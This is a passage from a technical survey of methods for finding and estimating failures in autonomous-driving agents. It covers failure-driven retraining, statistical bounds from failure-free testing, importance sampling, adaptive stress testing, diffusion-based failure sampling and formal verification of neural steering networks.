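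### Learning from failures on real roads

Companies that test driverless cars record a failure whenever a safety driver takes over. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked from 2,843 such takeovers in robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. They used the CARLA simulator to rebuild 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car overtaking and cutting back in sharply.

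The method first looks for when the trouble began. A prediction model, trained on the agent's own past experience, samples 1,000 positions where each road user might be one second later. If the real position has a probability below 0.01%, the method marks that moment as the start, because the agent has probably seldom met such behaviour. It then builds training episodes around the marked road user. Some replay the recorded behaviour exactly, while others let the road user react, so that the agent doesn't just memorise one recording.

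Zhou and colleagues trained on less than 5% of the cases of each type and tested on all of them and on milder versions in which the other road user moved only slightly.

| Training method | Collisions, crossing | Passed, crossing | Collisions, cut-in | Passed, cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random starting moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

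DRARL got stuck, meaning it neither collided nor passed, in 18% of crossing cases and 13% of cut-in cases, while the agent trained on plain replay never got stuck. The study included milder cases to reveal overcaution but does not report their results separately. It also includes no tests on other types of failure or on everyday traffic.

When training started at the moment of the takeover, the policy barely improved. By then the mistake had usually already happened. CounterPlay reports a similar result. Retries that started one second before the failure scored 62.8, and those that started three seconds before scored 65.2.

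*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026), another failure-driven method, collects a model's own unsafe plans and pairs each with a correction, the nearest human trajectory that would have been safe in that scene. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, from 87.7 to 91.2, and adding the corrections raised it to 91.7. Reinforcement learning alone also raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 1.4% to 2.2%. Adding the corrections lowered it to 1.3%, though the model made somewhat less progress along the route. These results may depend on the test, because training and testing covered the same types of failure and the other traffic in NAVSIM does not react.

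*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to diagnose why a policy failed, for example because it braked too late, and then generate scenarios that target the weakness. It rejects scenarios that are physically impossible or that no policy could survive. After training on the rest, four driving models' average success rates rose from 22–37% to 86–93%. However, the test scenarios came from SPHINX and the two methods it was compared with, so some closely resemble SPHINX's training scenarios. The paper reports no test of ordinary driving.

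### Repeatable failures and one-off events

Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that developers should concentrate on failures that recur. This is a vendor's view, and the company's posts describe its tools without measuring how much they reduce failures. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, the objective is

min over θ of max over s of E[loss on variations of scenario s]

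The maximum picks out the scenario that the system handles worst, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, and the average covers many versions of that scenario. Taking the maximum over single examples would be risky, because the worst example in a large dataset may be mislabeled. A tool called Meteor proposes a description of the failure, retrieves similar scenes and checks whether the system does badly on those too. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Meteor is designed to ignore "black swan" events, which are combinations of conditions so unusual that they are essentially unrepeatable. A second tool generates more variations of the failures that Meteor confirms.

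Mobileye also has a mathematical argument against simply collecting more data. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse a small network and find that a case ten times rarer needs 100 times as much data. Liu and Feng's calculation for reinforcement learning gives the same growth. The Mobileye network learns from labelled examples, so the result supports the general point more strongly than it supports any particular figure for a driving agent.

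One-off events may still add up to a large share of the danger. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a heavy tail, in which a huge number of kinds of event are each so unlikely that the training data probably contains none of them. If there were 100,000 such kinds and each occurred once in 10 billion kilometres, a car would meet one every 100,000 kilometres on average. Training on any single kind would hardly change that figure, so the agent would have to cope with most of them the first time it met them.

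## Estimating how often an agent will fail

The obvious way to measure a trained agent's failure probability is Monte Carlo testing, which means running the agent on randomly drawn scenarios and counting the failures. This works well for an agent that fails often, but a good agent may get through the whole test without failing. The tester then has to work out what that result implies about the agent's failure probability.

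### What a clean record shows

If the agent fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, its chance of getting through N runs without a failure is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs therefore has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

If an agent finishes testing without a failure, we can still calculate a 95% upper bound on its failure probability. An agent with a failure probability above this bound would finish the same tests without a failure less than 5% of the time.

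On nuPlan, for example, the Gigaflow agent had no at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Treating these scenarios as random draws gives an upper bound on the collision rate of 3/1,118, or about one at-fault collision in 370 scenarios. Each scenario lasts less than 15 seconds, so the test cannot rule out one such collision every hour and a half of driving.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to miles instead of runs. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

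Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering the distance without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

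Less severe failures are easier to measure because they happen more often. Americans had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that an agent matches that rate. A simulator as fast as Gigaflow could also cover 275 million miles in under three days. But Gigaflow reaches that speed by representing every road user as a box, and simulators that run a vehicle's complete driving software are much slower.

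### Evidence from an older version

The bound of 3/N assumes that p stays the same throughout the test. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption.

Suppose engineers retrain an agent after it has driven 200 million miles without a death. Those miles give an upper bound on the death rate of the old policy only. Retraining can change an agent's response to any scenario, and CounterPlay's policy lost some old skills even though it improved overall. If the engineers can't show which responses have stayed the same, it is safest to restart the count from zero.

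That is probably too strict for a small change. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with partial prior knowledge about the failure rate and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both. It can support stronger conclusions from limited data, but only if the prior knowledge is right. Other models extrapolate from how quickly earlier versions improved, but Zhao and colleagues warn that these can be seriously wrong, especially for highly reliable software.

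### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The tester draws scenarios from a mix Q instead of the natural mix D. Each failure then counts with the weight used earlier to correct oversampling in training, w(s) = D(s)/Q(s):

estimate = (1/N) × Σᵢ w(sᵢ) × Cᵢ

Cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure probability:

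Σ Q(s) × [D(s)/Q(s)] × f(s) = Σ D(s) × f(s) = p

Because Q(s) cancels, the tester can choose any mix of scenarios that gives some probability to every natural scenario in which the agent can fail. The choice of mix affects only how much the estimate varies from one test to the next.

Suppose an agent fails once in 100 runs in the hardest 1% of scenarios and once in a million runs in the rest. Its failure probability is

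0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in 9,900. Monte Carlo testing needs about 990,000 runs to estimate this with a standard error of 10%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* proves that the estimate varies least when Q(s) is proportional to D(s) × √f(s). For the hard scenarios, this product is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and for the rest it is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, so each group gets about half of the tests.

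| Scenarios | Natural share | Failure probability | Share of tests | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 1 in 100 | 50.3% | 0.0199 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.7% | 1.99 |

The variance per run falls from about 0.0001 to 0.000004, so about 39,000 runs give the same precision, roughly 25 times fewer than before.

Drawing scenarios in proportion to D(s) × f(s), without the square root, would be no better than Monte Carlo testing, even though 99% of the tests would be on the hard scenarios. Each failure in an ordinary scenario would have a weight of about 101, so a single one would double the estimate in a test of 990,000 runs.

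The tester doesn't know f and has to guess it, for example with a learned failure predictor. A poor guess makes the test less efficient but leaves the estimate unbiased, as long as the guess is never zero where the agent can fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* used such a predictor to test an agent that drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks. With the predictor, it took 750 runs to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for Monte Carlo testing.

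### When the tester overlooks a kind of failure

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in almost every test. Suppose the agent in the example also crashes every time a lorry stands across its lane, which happens in one scenario in 10,000. These crashes double its true failure probability to about 0.0002. But the tester's guess for the chance of a crash in front of such a lorry is one in 10 billion, so the test hardly ever includes these scenarios.

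In a test of 39,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that the lorry never appears. The estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true value. In the other 2% of tests, the lorry appears and the agent crashes. That crash has a weight of 199, which raises the estimate to more than 25 times the true value. The average over all tests is correct, but a tester who does only one test will probably get the low estimate.

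The usual error calculation won't reveal that a test has missed some failures, because it uses only the failures that the test found. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case with two separate failure regions, where the sampler targets only one. The estimate settles on the probability of that region alone, and with high probability its measured error looks acceptable.

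Monte Carlo testing would probably have found the lorry. In 39,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the lorry would appear about four times, with a 2% chance of not appearing at all. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* suggests running both kinds of test side by side and using the Monte Carlo result if it contains at least several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as Monte Carlo alone. Failures that are too rare for random testing and that the guess also misses would still go undetected.

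Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to identify a set of scenarios that includes every failure and possibly some safe scenarios, then estimate the probability of that set. The set is guaranteed to include every failure only if making a failing scenario more extreme in every respect never makes it safe. Traffic can violate this condition, since a car that cuts in much faster may be clear of the lane before the agent arrives.

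### Background vehicles that learn when to be dangerous

Importance sampling becomes harder when a test lasts for a whole drive. The other vehicles choose an action at every step, each altered choice has its own weight, and the weight of the drive is the product of these weights. If the average squared weight is 1.1 at each of 100 independent steps, it is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, for the drive. A few drives with very large weights then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most such methods can handle only short scenarios with few other road users.

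*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to change the probabilities of only the critical choices and leave all others at their natural values. A choice that keeps its natural probability has a weight of 1, so it adds no variance, however long the drive lasts.

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding vehicles when to act dangerously. The vehicle under test does not change. The manoeuvres and their natural probabilities come from recorded human driving.

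Suppose a lorry is alongside the vehicle under test, and a human lorry driver would cut in with a probability of one in 10,000. The trained network might raise this to one in 10. If the lorry cuts in, the weight of the drive is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and if it stays in its lane, by 0.9999/0.9 ≈ 1.11. A crash after the cut-in therefore counts as a thousandth of a crash, which restores the natural rate.

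To train this network, Feng and colleagues remove the uncritical states from the training data and join the critical ones together, so that the network learns only from moments when a manoeuvre could affect safety. This step, which gives dense reinforcement learning its name, applies Liu and Feng's argument about noisy gradients. The network is trained to minimise the variance of the crash-rate estimate. A network that caused as many crashes as possible would do badly at this, because it would keep finding the easiest crashes and neglect the rest.

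The researchers tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They used the urban track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility in Ann Arbor, and a highway track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, Michigan. The surrounding traffic was virtual, so a collision damaged nothing. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that this let the virtual vehicles create situations that are very rare on the road.

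Feng and colleagues report that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The gain depends on how rare the failures are and how well the network predicts where they will occur. In the example with hard and ordinary scenarios, the best mix was only 25 times faster, because half of the tests still had to use scenarios where the agent almost never fails.

### Later versions of the method

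Controlling the background vehicles requires knowing which manoeuvres are dangerous to the vehicle under test, and these differ from vehicle to vehicle. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment and, for three vehicles, compares the resulting crash-rate estimates with those from an unadapted environment.

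A two-part study from the Michigan group turns the approach into a test that an outside organization could run. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first simulate natural traffic in which drivers make mistakes. Each driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crash types resembles that in real crash records.

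At every step, the method then picks the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the vehicle under test. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, it multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to such a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the method makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. All the others drive naturally. The crash estimates come from a model of human driving, which stands in for the vehicle under test, so this version may still focus on the wrong situations if that vehicle fails where people don't.

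Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to a recent version of Autoware in a simulated copy of the Mcity track. Human drivers in this simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Autoware drove about 3,500 episodes, which took 936 hours of computing. Each episode was a lap of the route or a drive that ended early in a crash. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so this figure excludes any crashes its sensors would have caused.

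Autoware is a conventional driving system, but the test doesn't require knowledge of how the software works, so it could be applied to a reinforcement learning agent in the same way. The result is weak evidence about how accurately the method would measure the very low crash rate of a much safer agent. A vehicle that crashes every 330 miles would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation, which is enough to measure its crash rate without importance sampling.

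In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving in ten staged encounters on the real track, with a dummy car or a dummy child in its way. The Tesla passed all ten. They ran these tests only to show that the procedure is practical, and ten passes prove little about safety. Even if the encounters had been drawn at random, the results would have ruled out only failure probabilities above 26%.

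### How often a new type of scenario turns up

None of these estimates covers a burning lorry if the simulator never produces one. The tester can still use recorded driving to estimate how often something new will appear.

The Good–Turing estimate does this by counting the types of scenario that have occurred exactly once. Alan Turing and Irving Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. If n observations include φ₁ types that occurred exactly once, then

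chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ φ₁/n

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. Removing each observation in turn and checking whether its type appears among the others gives the share of observations that would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. An observation is a surprise exactly when its type occurred once. The estimate is slightly biased because each comparison uses n − 1 observations instead of n.

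Suppose a fleet records 10,000 scenarios and sorts them into types, 30 of which occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next scenario is of a new type is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. If the designers have added every recorded type to the training simulator, this is also an estimate of how often the agent will meet an unseen scenario.

The estimate can be imprecise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error for n observations is about 0.61/n in the worst case. With 10,000 observations, the typical error would then be 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the estimate. Most distributions give smaller errors, but a tester who wants a guarantee has to allow for the worst case. By a confidence bound used in *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which holds for any distribution, the chance of a new type in this example is at most 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

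Both calculations require independent observations from a distribution that stays the same. Scenarios recorded minutes apart on one road are not independent, and data from a summer in Phoenix can't show how often new types of scenario will turn up in a Boston winter.

#### What counts as a new type

The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides scenarios into types. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) tags each scenario with features such as a T-junction, oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian or sunny weather, and treats each combination of tags as a type. Each extra yes-or-no tag can double the number of types and leave more of them with a single example. The estimate is 100% if every scenario counts as its own type and zero if all scenarios count as one type.

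In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in recordings from German motorways. They used a neural network to sort the scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 types. They then added an imaginary type that makes up one scenario in 1,000, and calculated how many scenarios a dataset needs for a 95% chance of containing every type. The required number rose from 3,853 with 64 types to 35,773 with 253, because the finer division created more rare types.

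When the imaginary type made up only one scenario in 100,000, the number of types made little difference, and all three divisions needed about 300,000 scenarios. The 3/N rule gives the same number for a single type that rare. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to run far fewer simulations than their accuracy target required.

A tester could avoid types by calling a scenario new if it is farther than a set distance from every recorded scenario. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) finds that the probability of encountering such a scenario is difficult to estimate in general. The tester also has to decide how to measure distance, for example whether a burning lorry is closer to a parked lorry or to a bonfire.

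#### From new scenarios to failures

A new type of scenario may be harmless. SOTIF, a safety standard for automated driving, focuses on scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard's criterion is whether the likelihood of meeting such a scenario is sufficiently small. The Good–Turing estimate can serve only as a rough ceiling on that likelihood, because it also counts harmless new types. In the example, the ceiling is 0.3%, which is 3,000 times too high to support a claim of one failure in a million scenarios.

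More driving will lower the ceiling only slowly if the new kinds of event come from a heavy tail. In the earlier example of 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion kilometres, a fleet would meet about 9,000 of them exactly once in its first billion kilometres. Dividing that number by the distance gives one new kind every 110,000 kilometres, only slightly better than one every 100,000 at the start. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a tail like this, finding enough of the unknown hazards before deployment may be too expensive, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

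## Searching for scenarios in which an agent fails

To repair an agent, an engineer needs examples of its failures. Random testing finds few when failures are rare, so researchers have written programs that search for them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls this task falsification.

If a search crashes the agent in 90 of 100 runs, that rate mainly reflects how good the search is at choosing conditions that cause crashes, so it is not the agent's probability of failure. Importance weights can correct for this choice of conditions, but many searches do not keep them.

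### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary, as adversarial training does, but keeps the driving agent fixed. The adversary is a second reinforcement learning agent that chooses disturbances at each step, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed. It does not need access to the driving agent's network.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. Their aim was to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

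maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, and p is the tester's model of how likely each disturbance is. The adversary's reward is

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure, such as the distance between the car and a pedestrian.

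Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary gets a higher reward for more likely sequences of disturbances. Suppose one way of causing a crash needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their log-probabilities add up to −6.9 and −9.2, so the three small disturbances give the higher reward, and together they are ten times as likely. If the gap between R_E and −d is large enough, causing a failure raises the reward more than any gain in plausibility, so the adversary learns to cause failures first and then to find more likely ones.

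*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of them. It lost 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The smaller penalty for closer misses guided the adversary towards a collision before it had ever caused one.

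The search found collisions, but they were easy to find because it tested a version of the rule-based IDM driver that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues warned that this version was not a safe model. The experiment showed that the search works by having it find a weakness they already knew about.

The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel and searched for disturbances that made one system fail but not the other. An engineer could use this to look for skills that a driving agent has lost in retraining.

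### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure. Diffusion-based failure sampling tries to produce many different failures, each as often as it would occur among all failures:

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure), for every disturbance sequence x that causes a failure

P(failure) is the overall probability of failure. The method doesn't need to calculate it, so it can produce different failures in the right proportions without showing how common failures are overall.

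A diffusion model is a generator that turns random noise into a sample through many small steps, as in image generation. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train one to generate disturbances in repeated rounds:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the ordinary noise model, run the system on each and record how close it came to failure.
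2. Set a threshold that the most dangerous 30% to 50% of these runs meet, and train the diffusion model on them.
3. Ask the model for sequences that are still more dangerous, run the system on those and add the results to the data.
4. Tighten the threshold to match the new runs, retrain on all stored runs that meet it, and repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.

The early rounds can learn from near misses, so the method doesn't need a collection of failures to begin with.

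Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods on five problems, including a simulated spacecraft landing that fails about once in 1.8 million random runs. They measured coverage, the share of true failures that have at least one generated sample close by. Stress testing caused a failure in 91% of its samples but covered only 3% of the true failures. The diffusion model caused a failure in 67% of its samples but covered 88% of the true failures. A search with a high failure rate may therefore be finding the same failure repeatedly.

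### A search on a commercial lorry planner

Most tests of these methods used simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a commercial planner for driverless lorries. Stanford University and the lorry-automation company Torc Robotics carried out the study, which Torc funded. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the lorry on a motorway. The search could add errors only to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position.

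Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs of the commercial planner. By the 3/N rule, this rules out only failure probabilities above about one in 670. The rule-based IDM driver was far less reliable, crashing in 40% of random runs. After 1,000 training runs each, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and diffusion sampling in about 3%.

The diffusion model's disturbances were much more likely under the noise model, with an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for stress testing. If these are natural logarithms and the sequences are about equally long, a typical stress-testing sequence was roughly 10^600 times less probable. The gap is so large because probabilities multiply over every step, so errors that are each only somewhat too large make the whole sequence extremely improbable. Stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, but the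 failures it found here were far from the most likely. Warner and colleagues found that its adversary pushed the perceived position right before pushing it left, although only the leftward error helped cause a collision.

The diffusion model's sequences were about as probable as ordinary random ones, yet random testing never produced a collision. Similarly, any sequence of 100 coin tosses is as likely as any other, but someone waiting for a specific one will almost certainly never see it. The probability of a single failing sequence is therefore not enough to estimate how often the lorry would crash, which also depends on how many such sequences there are.

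#### Which of the collisions were avoidable

Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions. Warner and colleagues class four as physically unavoidable, because the lorry would at some point have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. They attribute the other five to the planner.

This test may class too many collisions as unavoidable, because a lorry that brakes too late also needs impossibly hard braking just before it hits something. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time-to-collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact. An earlier response might have prevented some of the four collisions.

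Warner and colleagues also looked for patterns in 300 failures from stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements by a few main directions of variation. They then sorted the failures into three groups. Replaying the typical errors of each group caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors, so an engineer would know which measurement to improve first.

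#### What the result depends on

Warner and colleagues assumed a noise model rather than measuring a real sensor. The errors grow with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They treated this as the most noise that a safety specification would allow, and argue that any sensor within the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

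That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. In the model, the errors at successive steps are independent, so they tend to cancel out. A real sensor could place a vehicle half a metre too far to the left for several seconds, and such a small, lasting error might be more dangerous than larger ones that keep changing direction.

The planner also did not learn to drive by reinforcement learning. It uses a hierarchy of rules to choose among possible paths, then refines the choice by mathematical optimisation. The study is good evidence that these searches can find failures in a reliable system, but not direct evidence about how a reinforcement learning agent fails.

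### An adversarial vehicle against neural driving policies

In an earlier experiment, described in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) attacked two neural networks, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. Each network controls a car on a straight motorway and tries to stay two seconds behind the car in front.

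The adversary drove the car in front. At each step it received a reward of 1/h, capped at 100, where h is the time gap to the follower in seconds, so it gained most by getting the follower dangerously close. It could not alter the follower's observations, and its speed and acceleration stayed within set limits. A collision therefore meant that the follower had failed to respond to a physically possible manoeuvre.

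Both networks had already passed a 10-hour test without a collision. The researchers had scripted the lead car's manoeuvres in that test, including emergency braking. The imitation network looked safer because its minimum time gap was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the reinforcement learning agent.

The adversary reversed that ranking. In 50,000 episodes against each network, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement learning agent. The scripted test had missed a flaw in the imitation network, which accelerated to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking. The adversary learned to open a gap, wait until the follower was accelerating hard, and then brake.

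All 16 collisions with the reinforcement learning agent happened when the lead car could go faster than 30 metres per second, the highest speed in the agent's training. The adversary never made the agent crash when the lead car was limited to speeds from training. This fits the distinction between familiar and unseen scenarios, but 16 collisions in a one-lane task are little evidence about driving in general.

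*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that brings adversarial vehicles to the test track. The surrounding vehicles can be physical or simulated, and they become more aggressive when the vehicle under test performs well.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

A search can waste time on crashes that no driver could have prevented. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran adaptive stress testing with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25 failures, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped, so an engineer can learn almost nothing from them.

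Two changes to the reward were tried. One rewards failures whose paths differ from those already found. Of the 25 failures found with this change, four happened because the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and six because the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

The other change is to count a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes too small. In most of the collisions found this way, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors led it to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. Counting only these collisions makes the failures more useful, but the search then misses any dangerous behaviour that the rules permit.

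Kuutti and colleagues also found that each training run converged on a single way of causing crashes, which differed between runs. Repeating the search from scratch can therefore reveal more types of failure, but it takes more computation, and a type that is hard to find may not turn up in any of the runs.

Diffusion models are less prone to this problem but can still have it. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first trained one model on collisions with a car that could enter a junction from any of four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were far more common, so they soon dominated the training data, and the model failed to capture the other directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved this, but that approach only works for types of failure that testers know about in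 advance.

### How many failures a search misses

In an earlier study of the same junction, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) measured how many failures such models miss. They first ran random tests on a computer cluster for three weeks to collect at least about 1,000 true collisions for each direction. The car under test again used a rule-based IDM driver, and the disturbances were errors in its observations of the other car.

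| Other car comes from | Collisions in random tests | Collisions among generated samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 80% |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 90% |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 78% |

The model produced collisions more often than random testing did, and the gain ranged from about 6 times for cars from the north to almost 150,000 times for cars from the south. Larger gains did not always come with better coverage. For cars from the west, the model produced collisions over 400 times as often as random testing, but its samples closely matched only 43% of the true collisions. The comparison method, which fits a simple bell-shaped distribution to the most dangerous samples, covered 24% of collisions for the west and none for the south.

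These coverage figures could be calculated only because random testing could find the true collisions, which took 707 million runs for the south. A full driving system in a detailed simulator is far too slow for that many runs, so a tester searching for failures in a very safe agent usually can't tell what share of them the search has found.

When a search finds no failures, the agent may be safe, or the search may have been too weak or too short. In one of Kuutti and colleagues' settings, the adversary's first collision with the reinforcement learning agent came after about 2,450 episodes on average, and each run lasted only 2,500. If they had stopped at 2,400, they might have concluded that the agent was safe in that setting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that falsification generally cannot prove that there are no failures.

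The search also covers only the disturbances that the tester chooses to vary. However long it runs, a search over sensor errors will never include a burning lorry on the road.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove that an agent won't fail on any input in a precisely defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. A common technique for neural networks is bound propagation, which starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If every output in that range is safe, the network is safe for every input in the set. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so the verifier may reject a safe network but should not approve one that breaks the stated condition.

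In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images at a constant 20 miles per hour. The networks have 5,152 to 101,888 neurons and learned by imitation. The inputs were blends of a clear image and one showing fog, night or low sun from the same position on the road. The verifier checked every strength of blend and calculated how far each condition could shift the steering on average over the route.

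The proof depends on that steering condition, which does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. On one road, a network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, yet its calculated steering shift at that strength was only 69% of the limit. The verifier did not certify this network, because the shift slightly exceeded the limit in fog of 41% strength. But the failures happened at full strength, where the condition held, possibly because steering errors to the left and right cancel in the average. The images also came from fixed positions along the route, so the proof does not cover the camera's view once the car has drifted.

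*Vancomycert* (2026) points out that proofs about a network alone cannot establish that a closed-loop system stays safe over time. Researchers can establish this by first proving that a set of control rules keeps the system safe, then verifying that the network always obeys those rules. They have done so for aircraft collision avoidance. For a car in traffic, such a proof would also need assumptions about what other drivers can do.

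Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the question is simpler. The benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where the tools try to prove that small pixel changes cannot change the label. A control benchmark, on the stability of a drone simulated in two dimensions, is far smaller. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for driving is describing realistic disturbances mathematically. If a verifier allows pixel changes large enough to turn day into night, it also allows countless images that no camera could produce.

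## Predicting failure from an agent's training history

A search for failures starts with no information about where the agent is weak, so it has to run the agent many times. But by the end of training, earlier versions of the agent have already driven hundreds of thousands of episodes and failed in many of them. A failure predictor can learn from the records of these episodes which scenarios are hard, and a tester can then run the finished agent on those first.

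### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

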